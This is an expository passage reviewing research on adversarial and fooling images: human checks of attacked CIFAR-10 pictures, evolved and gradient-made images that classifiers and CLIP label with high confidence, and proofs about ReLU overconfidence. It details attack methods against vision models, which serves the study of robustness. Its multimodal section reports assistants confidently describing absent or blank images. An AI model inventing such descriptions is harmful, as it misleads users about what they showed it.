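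They constructed a small mathematical example of the same effect. Each input has a feature $x_1$, equal to $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, whose sign is the correct class. A second feature, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$. It is almost unrelated to the class in general, but matches it about 95% of the time in the cleaned-up training data. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is therefore about 95% accurate on that data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its label. This makes it extremely robust by the usual measure, but a change slightly larger than $\tfrac12$ can reverse the sign of $x_1$, and so the correct class, while the classifier's label stays the same.

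The example suggests that varying the irrelevant features during training could help. Networks trained on shifted and rotated digits agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method had yet improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to the other kind.

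### Colour photographs at larger bounds

The MNIST bound of 0.4 is almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, so the digit results don't show that the CIFAR-10 bound is too large. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treated changes to CIFAR-10 pictures within 8/255 as invisible. They judged that at 16/255 some pictures look unchanged while others have partly turned into another class, and that at 32/255 many have completely turned into another class.

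Ordinary adversarial training handles the middle range badly. Doubling the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one standard method's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81% to 65%. In an example from Addepalli and colleagues, a picture of a frog altered within 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog". They instead train the network to give such pictures a blend of its predictions for the original and for a more heavily altered version, so a frog that is turning into a deer can get a mixed label. No person labels these pictures during training, so the method works only as far as the network's own predictions already match what people see.

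Reznik and colleagues looked for a link between robustness and agreement with people in 17 robust ImageNet models and found none in either direction. Their generated images lie outside any perturbation bound, so the result doesn't contradict the trade-off on MNIST. It suggests that a higher score under attack, at the bounds now in use, doesn't predict how a model will label images outside those bounds.

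### What people see at the standard bound

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the assumption about 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 model labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack and got the other 2,629 wrong, including about 630 that it mislabels even without an attack. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The people later labelled the unaltered versions too.

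Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. They required high confidence from a single rater because people often guessed right without seeing the object clearly, and such guesses would have made spoiled pictures count as valid.

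The invalid pictures are either ambiguous, with no clear object, or deceptive. In the deceptive ones, 39% of the total, most participants made the same "mistake" as the model, often because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The correct label has changed and the classifier's label has changed with it, but the benchmark records a failure because it still uses the old label. This is neither a sensitivity-based error in the intended sense nor an invariance-based one. It happened on roughly 280 pictures, or 2.8% of the test set.

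Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its errors are still errors by human standards.

The result conflicts with the view that changes within 8/255 are invisible, probably in part because of the choice of target model. Meaningless noise can fool a weak network without altering the object, but a robust network is unaffected by most such noise, so an attacker has to change features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which images misled people more easily when the attacked network had been robustly trained. If this holds generally, the share of invalid pictures will grow as defences improve.

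Adversarial training can also produce images that no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ten-step attack used in training changed so much that it could pass for a dog, though the network would have learned to label it "horse".

### The estimated ceiling of 90%

The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked pictures. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues compare this with a ceiling that they derived separately, from a scaling law. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For $N$ parameters and $D$ training pictures of ideal quality, theirs is

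$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

As $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches 0.48. A second fitted formula converts loss into accuracy under attack, and at this limit the accuracy is $1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48 \approx 0.90$. By this law, even matching the human estimate would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips.

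The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The best networks in the study reached about 75%, so the 90% ceiling comes from extending both formulas well beyond the data. The human figure comes from pictures made to fool one model, and an attack on a model near the ceiling would produce different pictures. People also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors.

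A program can match the original labels more often than people do. The certified MNIST classifier kept the original label on 96% of the altered digits, including most of those that people had relabelled. A CIFAR-10 model might exceed 90% accuracy by picking up traces of the original that no person can see. It would then score well on the deceptive pictures by giving answers that people consider wrong.

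The study also had only three participants, all of whom belonged to the research team and knew CIFAR-10 well. They had to choose one of the ten classes and could not answer "none of these", so an ambiguous picture could pass as valid on lucky guesses. GPT-4's answers also counted in the vote on validity, although it named only 44% of the attacked pictures correctly. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels square and contain little detail, so the share of invalid pictures could be quite different for large photographs.

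### A dispute over one defence

The same problem arose in 2024 and 2025 in a dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines a network's answers from several of its layers and from copies of the picture at several resolutions. Critics reported that an attack had reduced the defence's robust accuracy almost to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the critics' program measured each round of changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. With a bound of 8/255 per round, the total change could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds, enough to obscure the picture with noise.

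Fort then attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper bound, and argued that many of its remaining failures were reasonable. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house that the model labelled "road" and an altered picture of the sea that it labelled "mountain". Most of the audience agreed with the model. This is weak evidence, because he showed only two pictures and the audience chose from a short list of classes.

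In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the critics corrected the error with a new attack that stayed within 8/255. It still lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Some of the label changes made visual sense, such as one from cat to dog, and others did not. Neither side counted how many pictures had really changed class, so nobody knows how much of the drop came from what people would call errors.

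### Measuring direction as well as size

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed replacing the fixed bound with a measure that depends on the direction of a change. They call a direction $u$ unsafe at image $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the correct class, and write $g(x,u)$ for the distance to that point. The threat of a change $\delta$ is its largest component along any unsafe direction, as a fraction of that distance:

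$$d(x, \delta) = \sup_{u \text{ unsafe}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{g(x, u)}$$

Heavy noise or blur can be large but have a low threat, because it does not point towards another class. In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an $\ell_\infty$ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave the fruit recognisable, while the fourth change gives the picture a different class. The threat measure separates this change from the other three.

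Computing the exact version requires knowing where the oracle's labels change. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as the classification task. Muthukumar and colleagues instead estimate the unsafe directions from training pictures of other classes. This approximation may miss changes towards kinds of picture that the training set lacks, such as those in the altered MNIST digits.

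### Benchmarks that check the label

Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid pictures from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Their list of 727 comes from an attack on one model, but an attack on another model would make different pictures invalid. A lasting fix would require checking the altered pictures after each attack.

Researchers who generate test pictures from scratch check more closely what each picture shows, because they can't rely on a small bound on changes to an existing picture. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has people judge separately whether a picture belongs to the task and whether it still shows the intended class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also records how often people answer "unsure", as a sign that a picture may no longer be a valid input.

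In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted only 11 of 25 generated digits (44%) as valid examples of their class. Keeping the generator closer to its typical output raised the share to 80%.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to add snow, cartoon style and other shifts to pictures of ImageNet objects at increasing strengths. At the strongest setting in their labelled sample, 2,110 of 2,966 pictures still showed their class. To avoid having people check every picture, the researchers built an automatic filter that compares each one with a description of its class and with the unshifted original. It removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class and 12% of those that still showed it. An earlier filter that used only the description removed 90% and 36% respectively. Many of the pictures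 it discarded were valid but difficult, so it made classifiers look more robust than they were. People checked 300 pictures from the finished benchmark and found three that no longer showed their class.

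## Unrecognisable images labelled with near certainty

The altered photographs and generated digits so far all showed an object, or were meant to. An attacker who doesn't need an object can search the whole space of images. Inputs without a recognisable object come in three kinds:

- plain random noise, which nobody has fitted to any network;
- noise optimised for a label, where a search has adjusted the pixels until a network gives that label with high confidence, although a person still sees only static;
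- patterns that resemble an object once someone names it, such as red stitching on a white ground, which may look like nothing in particular until the viewer hears the word "baseball".

People would answer "none of these" for static, whether or not a search produced it. For the patterns, their answer may depend on whether they have heard the classifier's label.

### Evolving an image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced both optimised noise and suggestive patterns using an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's confidence in each class, not its parameters. The program stores the best image found so far for every class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, changes it slightly and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets higher confidence. An image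 that does well for one kind of lizard can therefore become the starting point for another, and within a single run the final images for three kinds of lizard looked alike.

The images the search can find depend on how the program represents them. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, 784 for a digit and 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 for a colour picture. The values start at random, and each initially has a 10% chance of changing when the program alters the image. That rate halves every 1,000 generations. Each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, so the images tend to keep looking like static.

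The indirect encoding is a small compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It takes the position $(x, y)$ of a pixel and outputs the colour at that position, so a change to one of its parameters can alter the whole picture. Its components are simple functions, such as a Gaussian curve applied to $x$, which makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to $y$, which repeats the pattern from top to bottom.

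On the website PicBreeder, people had bred CPPN images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and some of the results looked like real objects. An ImageNet classifier's first guess for these images was often close to the name the breeders had chosen. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their search would also produce recognisable images.

### Digits and photographs

The attacks targeted two networks. LeNet, a small network that classifies digits, mislabels 0.94% of the MNIST test images. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, gives the wrong top-ranked label for 42.6% of photographs.

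| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

With direct encoding, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images of static for all ten digits that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. The CPPN images contain strokes, and some features recur from run to run. Images labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Even so, the researchers could not recognise the CPPN images as digits.

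Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST was so small that a network might overfit its training images. For most classes in ImageNet, which is more than twenty times as large, the direct search never found static that AlexNet labelled with high confidence, although it reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The CPPN search did far better with a quarter as many generations.

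AlexNet is no more confident about real photographs than about the evolved patterns. Its median confidence is 60.3% on the ImageNet validation photographs and 86.7% on the ones it labels correctly. Rejecting every image labelled with less than 88.11% confidence would stop about half of the evolved patterns, but also more than half of the photographs that AlexNet labels correctly.

The search did worst on about 130 dog and cat classes. One possible reason is that AlexNet had seen so many dogs and cats in training that it overfitted them less. Another is that softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1. If a pattern gives Japanese spaniel and Blenheim spaniel equal scores, neither can get a probability above 0.5, so the search has to find a pattern that favours one breed over similar ones. If softmax is the cause, a finer list of labels lowers the confidence without making the network any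 better at telling a dog from a pattern.

### Patterns that make sense once named

Many of the CPPN images contain features of their class. The starfish image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues thought that people would not name the object without the label but, once they knew the label, could often begin to see why the network had chosen it. A few images, including those for a matchstick and a ping-pong ball, look quite like photographs of the object when seen beside them.

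The search selects images only by the classifier's confidence, so an image can score highly with features that distinguish starfish from the other 999 classes, without showing a whole starfish. Many of the images repeat a single element across the picture. When the researchers erased some of the copies, confidence often fell, but only slightly.

The three researchers judged the images unrecognisable themselves, without asking a panel to label them. They also noticed that someone who knew the label could see traces of the class in some of the directly encoded static. There is therefore no sharp boundary between optimised noise and suggestive patterns, and only an experiment with human viewers could determine where a particular image falls.

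### Following the gradient

With access to the network's parameters, an attacker can use gradients in place of evolution. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the probability $p_k$ of a chosen class:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_k(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step. They stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images are mostly unrecognisable and look different from both kinds of evolved image. The method is close to the usual gradient attack on a photograph, but it doesn't start from a photograph or limit the size of the perturbation.

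Mild constraints made the images easier to recognise and lowered confidence only slightly. When the researchers shrank the image 1% towards the average picture at every step, some features of the class became visible and the average confidence was still 98.6%. With a smaller step size and stronger blurring, some shapes became clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence. AlexNet can thus be nearly as confident in an image with visible dog faces as in one without them. An unconstrained search presumably ends at an image without recognisable features because such images are far more numerous.

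### Transfer between networks

An image fitted to one network might work only because of accidents in that network's training. To check, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, evolved CPPN images for each, and tested each network's images on the other. The two ImageNet networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images on average, compared with about 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. For the MNIST pair, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

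Networks with different designs gave the same label less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. So some of what the search exploits is common to networks trained on the same photographs, but much of it is specific to one design or training run.

Averaging several networks didn't prevent fooling either. After 4,000 generations, images evolved against the mean confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median was 65.2%. CaffeNet is only a slight variation on AlexNet, so the group was less varied than it sounds.

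### Training with a "fooling" class

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the traditional remedy of adding an extra class for such images. They filled this class with CPPN images from their searches, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and then ran the search again against the new network.

The remedy failed on digits. The second network had 6,000 fooling images in its training set, about as many as it had of each digit, but the search still found images that it labelled with a median confidence of 97.42%. The researchers kept adding 1,000 new fooling images and training another network, until they had fifteen. The median dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of that network's training set. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

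The extra class worked much better on photographs. It held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary ImageNet class. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which seems plausible, since digits are themselves a few simple strokes.

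They also ran 70 PicBreeder images, which people had bred until they resembled something, through the retrained network. It put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, so it had learned to recognise CPPN images in general, including ones that show an object. Because the new search used the same generator as the training examples, the fall to 11.7% is weak evidence about how the network would treat static or patterns from another generator.

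### Newer networks and nearly black images

Both evolutionary searches still work on two better classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. AlexNet's low average confidence on static was due more to the short search than to any resistance in the network. A longer direct search raises that average over the 1,000 classes from 38% to 94%.

A much simpler search is enough. It works on a single image, which starts completely black. The program changes a few pixels and retains the change only if confidence in the target class rises. It needs no population of images and no pattern generator. The finished images are still almost entirely black:

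| Network | Pixels changed, average | Confidence in the target class, average |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.3% | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.6% | 99% |

For ViT-B/16, the median confidence over all classes reaches 95% after about 13,700 queries, each a single run of the network on one image. The search also works from a white canvas, though more slowly, and works least well from a canvas of random pixels.

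ViT-B/16 appears to be the easiest of the three networks to fool, although the ranking depends on the search. With CPPN images and the shorter search, AlexNet's average confidence is 77%, compared with 69% for ViT-B/16 and 50% for ResNet-50. AlexNet is easier to fool than ResNet-50 with patterns but slightly harder with nearly black images. One trained network of each design is too small a sample to attribute these differences to the design.

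Adding a class for fooling images does little to lower these networks' confidence in such images. After retraining and a somewhat longer search, average confidence in the nearly black images is 78% for AlexNet, 82% for ResNet-50 and 99.99% for ViT-B/16, slightly higher than before. For CPPN images on AlexNet, it falls from 77% to 71%, a much smaller drop than Nguyen and colleagues found. The exception is ResNet-50 on directly encoded static, where confidence drops from 72% to 16%. However, this is a weaker test of the remedy because the retraining adjusted only the last layer of each network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network.

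### Noise that nobody optimised

Plain random noise is the case that could arise without an attacker, for example from a faulty camera. Goodfellow and colleagues' network confidently labelled some of this noise "frog". But the direct search on AlexNet started from plain noise, and for most classes it did not reach high confidence even after thousands of generations. This suggests that an attacker who wants a particular label can't expect to get it from a random draw.

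White noise can also acquire structure inside a network. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed white noise to transformers trained on unlabelled pictures. Such a network divides an image into patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each one. In two recent models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the strongest components of the features formed grids or smooth waves across the image, although neighbouring patches of white noise are unrelated and their features should show no spatial pattern. Much of this response recurred on fresh noise. The effect was faint in the older DINO.

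Lin and colleagues traced the difference to a training task in which the network predicts the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. The task rewards filling in content that the input lacks. They trained otherwise identical networks with and without this task, and the pattern stayed strong up to the last layers only in the network trained with it. These models don't assign labels, so the finding can't explain the frog, but it does make it less surprising that a classifier could treat different samples of static as the same thing.

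### One image for many captions

CLIP, an image-text model from 2021, has no fixed list of labels and can compare an image with any caption. It converts the image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$ and the caption $c$ into a vector $f(c)$, and its score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x)^\top f(c)}{\|g(x)\| \, \|f(c)\|}$$

A score of 1 would be a perfect match, but in practice even a good match gets only about 0.3.

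CLIP's captions are open-ended, so one of them can describe noise. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score ten famous paintings and an image of random noise against the paintings' titles and the caption "Random noise image". Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title. The noise scored at most 0.18 with any title and 0.28 with its own caption, the same score that *The Starry Night* got with its title. CLIP therefore identified plain noise correctly when the list of captions included a description of it.

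Optimised images defeat it. Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that would score highly with all the titles at once, by raising whichever score was lowest:

$$\max_x \; \min_{k} \; s(x, c_k)$$

Following the gradient from random pixels produced an unrecognisable image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every one of the ten titles, well above any of the paintings. Its score with "Random noise image" was only 0.24. An evolutionary search, which did not use CLIP's parameters and varied the input to an image generator instead of the pixels, reached scores of 0.32 to 0.38 with the titles.

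They repeated the experiment with 25 ImageNet classes, each with 50 validation photographs. The gradient image outscored 1,249 of the 1,250 photographs (99.92%) on the photographs' own class names. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. Images made by a related method fooled two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP.

These images differ from the ones that fooled AlexNet. If an image fits ten titles almost equally well, a softmax over the titles would spread the probability among them instead of giving one title near certainty. The danger is greater in image search, which ranks pictures against a single caption, because the same unrecognisable image could come first for many different queries.

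A third method started from an existing picture and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 15/255. The resulting image scored 0.45 to 0.49 with the titles but still looked much like a natural image, so it belongs with the perturbed photographs. Bounds of 10/255 or less gave poor results.

Freiberger and colleagues connect the weakness to the low scores that even real photographs get with their own captions. CLIP places images and captions in separate parts of its vector space, a separation known as the modality gap. No photograph gets very close to its caption, so an image unlike any photograph can get closer. When the researchers moved the two groups of vectors towards each other, the gradient image outscored only 3.2% of the photographs. A new search against the adjusted model produced an image that outscored 63.2%, so the adjustment worked far better on old fooling images than on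 new ones, as retraining on digits had.

### Assistants that can answer "nothing"

Multimodal assistants join an image encoder to a language model and reply in words, so they can say "there is nothing in this picture" instead of naming an object. Whether they do depends on the model and, to a surprising degree, on the question.

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) tested two older assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-OWL2, by showing them pure noise and asking about an object that wasn't there. Asked where the object was, they said it wasn't there 69% and 72% of the time. The rates fell to 15% and 16% for questions about the object's surroundings, and to 10% and 12% for questions about what would change without the object. The scoring relied on negative words such as "no" and "not", so a reply that simply described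 the static could have counted as a failure, and these rates may be too low.

Adding "unknown" to the possible answers helps only some models. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models this option and mixed each photograph with noise, three parts noise to one part picture. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 78%, Molmo-7B 16%, and the other four 3% or less. Some of the picture survives in such a mixture, so choosing another answer isn't always a mistake. With no picture, any other answer is a guess, yet six of the seven models chose "unknown" less than 1% of the time, including Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B.

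Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, let nine open models answer freely about images that were mainly black. Two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer, or pointed out that the image was blank, in 93% to 98% of cases. Pixtral-12B invented an answer in 72%. A simple classifier could tell from any model's internal values, with at least 99% accuracy, whether the image was black or real, so failure to detect the blank image can't explain the invented answers. Within two model families, the larger model invented answers more often than the smaller one from the same generation.

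The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL refused almost every black image in Hong and Quan's test, but it almost never chose "unknown" in the test by Lan and colleagues, even without an image. The inputs were not identical, but the answer format may matter more. The model can say that the picture is black in a free reply, whereas a short list of options encourages it to pick one.

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed models 400 patches, each a single flat colour, and varied only the wording of the question. Each version asked for one of five categories, including "human" and "other". Qwen2-VL-2B labelled none of the patches human when the question gave only the category names, but labelled all 400 human when the categories were described as kinds of face, with "other" as "none of the above". When asked to describe 20 such patches, it reported a person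 in every one. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 12% of the patches human with the first wording and none with the second, but it labelled every patch human when told that the crop might contain a face-like pattern.

*MIRAGE* (2026) found a related fault in the leading commercial models of late 2025. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others with questions about a picture that nobody had attached, and all of them confidently described visual details, more than 60% of the time on average. Since there was no image, these descriptions must have come from the question and what the models had learned in training.

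## Why confidence stays high far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues explained their fooling images by noting that an ordinary classifier is a discriminative model. It estimates the probability of each label given a picture, $p(y \mid x)$, but not how probable the picture itself is. Such a model divides the whole space of images among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part the training examples occupy. CIFAR-10, for example, has only 5,000 training examples of each class. A picture can therefore lie deep inside the region for "frog" and still be far from every photograph of a frog.

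The size of the region alone doesn't explain the confidence, because a classifier could label most of the space "frog" with a probability of 11%, just ahead of the other nine classes. The hypothesis also depends on confidence rising with distance from the boundary between classes. This happens in a linear classifier, because the gap between two classes' scores is proportional to the distance from the boundary between them.

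A generative model learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of a picture $x$ and a label $y$, which also gives $p(x)$, the probability of the picture alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggested discounting a classifier's confidence wherever $p(x)$ is low, but in 2015 they knew of no generative model that worked well on ImageNet. A generative model can still mislabel altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that got 0.88% of the MNIST test digits wrong, and altering the digits with the fast gradient sign method raised its error rate to 97.5%. They didn't check whether $p(x)$ was low for the altered digits, so the test doesn't show whether discounting would have helped.

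### From a digit to rubbish along one line

Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 4 by varying amounts, both forwards and backwards along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, and plotted the network's ten scores at each point. The network labelled the image 4 only on a short stretch around the original. Beyond that, the label was wrong over a wide range. As the change grew, the digit became unrecognisable and the gaps between the scores became extreme.

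The scores show no break at the point where a person stops seeing a 4. They follow the same nearly straight lines from the slightly altered digit to the unrecognisable one, so along this line of inputs the adversarial example and the fooling image belong to one region, with the fooling image farther from the original digit. The plot covers one digit and one network, but the linear account of small perturbations predicts these straight lines.

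### Random points

Goodfellow and colleagues tested how classifiers treat points chosen without any search. They drew every value of each input at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
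| MNIST, the same with a separate yes-or-no output per class | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, linear classifier with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, radial basis function network | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, deep network with softmax | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear classifier has the same fault, so depth isn't necessary for it. Softmax isn't the whole cause either. When the network had a separate output for each of the ten digits, all ten could have been negative, but at least one was positive for 68% of the samples.

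Nearly half of the false positives on CIFAR-10 were labeled "frog", and none were labeled "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". But the regions for these missing classes were close to the random samples. After a single gradient step toward "truck", the classifier labeled a random sample "truck" every time. The same method worked 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class.

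However, the test measures confidence at points outside the space of images as well as far from the data. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about a third of the values in a standard normal sample fall in that range. Half are negative, which would mean pixels darker than black.

### Why scaling an input drives confidence to one

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the observation for networks built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. The networks may have fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, with average or max pooling.

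Suppose we fix which units are on and which are off. Each unit then either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula,

$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

with one row $v_k$ of the matrix $V$ and one offset $a_k$ for each class $k$. The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex region with flat sides. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, and therefore a finite number of regions.

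Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ traces a ray from the origin, the input whose values are all zero. A convex region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

Inside that last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the weighted sum of the input's values. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest weighted sum. Its lead over any other class $l$ is

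$$\alpha \, \langle v_{k^*} - v_l, \, x \rangle + a_{k^*} - a_l.$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the offsets stay fixed, so the lead grows without limit. Softmax then gives

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_l, \, x \rangle - (a_{k^*} - a_l)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1.$$

The proof fails only if two classes tie for the largest weighted sum. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical rows in any region, and they consider such rows very unlikely in a trained network. The remaining ties occur on a set of inputs with zero volume, so the result holds for almost every $x$.

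In a two-class network with no offsets, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies both scores by $\alpha$. If the scores for an input differ by 0.5, the leading class has a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. Multiplying the input by 10 increases the difference to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. The relative brightness of the pixels hasn't changed, so the scaled input contains no new evidence about the class.

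Correcting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help. A common calibration method divides all the scores by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the input only has to be ten times larger to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because inputs far from the training data have high confidence. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change in the network's architecture could remove the problem.

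### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its scores from distances to stored points instead of from weighted sums of pixel values. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the stored points are the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

Every term shrinks towards zero as $x$ moves away from the training data, so all the scores approach zero and softmax approaches an even spread. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |c_{jl} - c_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes. No two scores can then differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that every class has a probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

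$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

For example, with ten classes, $A = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any distance above about 2.2.

This explains the zero in the noise test. The RBF network of Goodfellow and colleagues also had low confidence when it mislabelled adversarial examples. It mislabelled 55.4% of digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

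But RBF networks generalise poorly. Shifting a 7 by a few pixels can move it a long way in pixel distance, so an RBF network may lose confidence in it, as it would with static. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a trade-off between linear units, which respond to everything in a certain direction, including much that they shouldn't, and RBF units, which respond only near one point and miss legitimate variations. They tried to combine the benefits of both in deep RBF networks and other designs with squared terms. Every model whose squared terms inhibited its responses enough to resist perturbation had a high error rate even on its training set.

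### Pictures have a limited range

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues say it does not directly apply to images. They tested how far the effect extends on four networks, including one trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each network, they generated noise with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and found the smallest factor by which they could multiply it to make the network 99.9% confident. They then brought the scaled noise back into the image range by replacing every value above 1 with 1, and counted how often confidence was still above 95%.

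| Training data | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after return to the image range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

So valid images with this fault are easy to construct, but the theorem doesn't explain why the figures in the last column are so high. Cutting off the values moves the input off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at full brightness, so the input to the CIFAR-10 network was presumably a nearly white picture with coloured specks. The network's confidence there depends on the regions inside the image range, which the proof doesn't cover.

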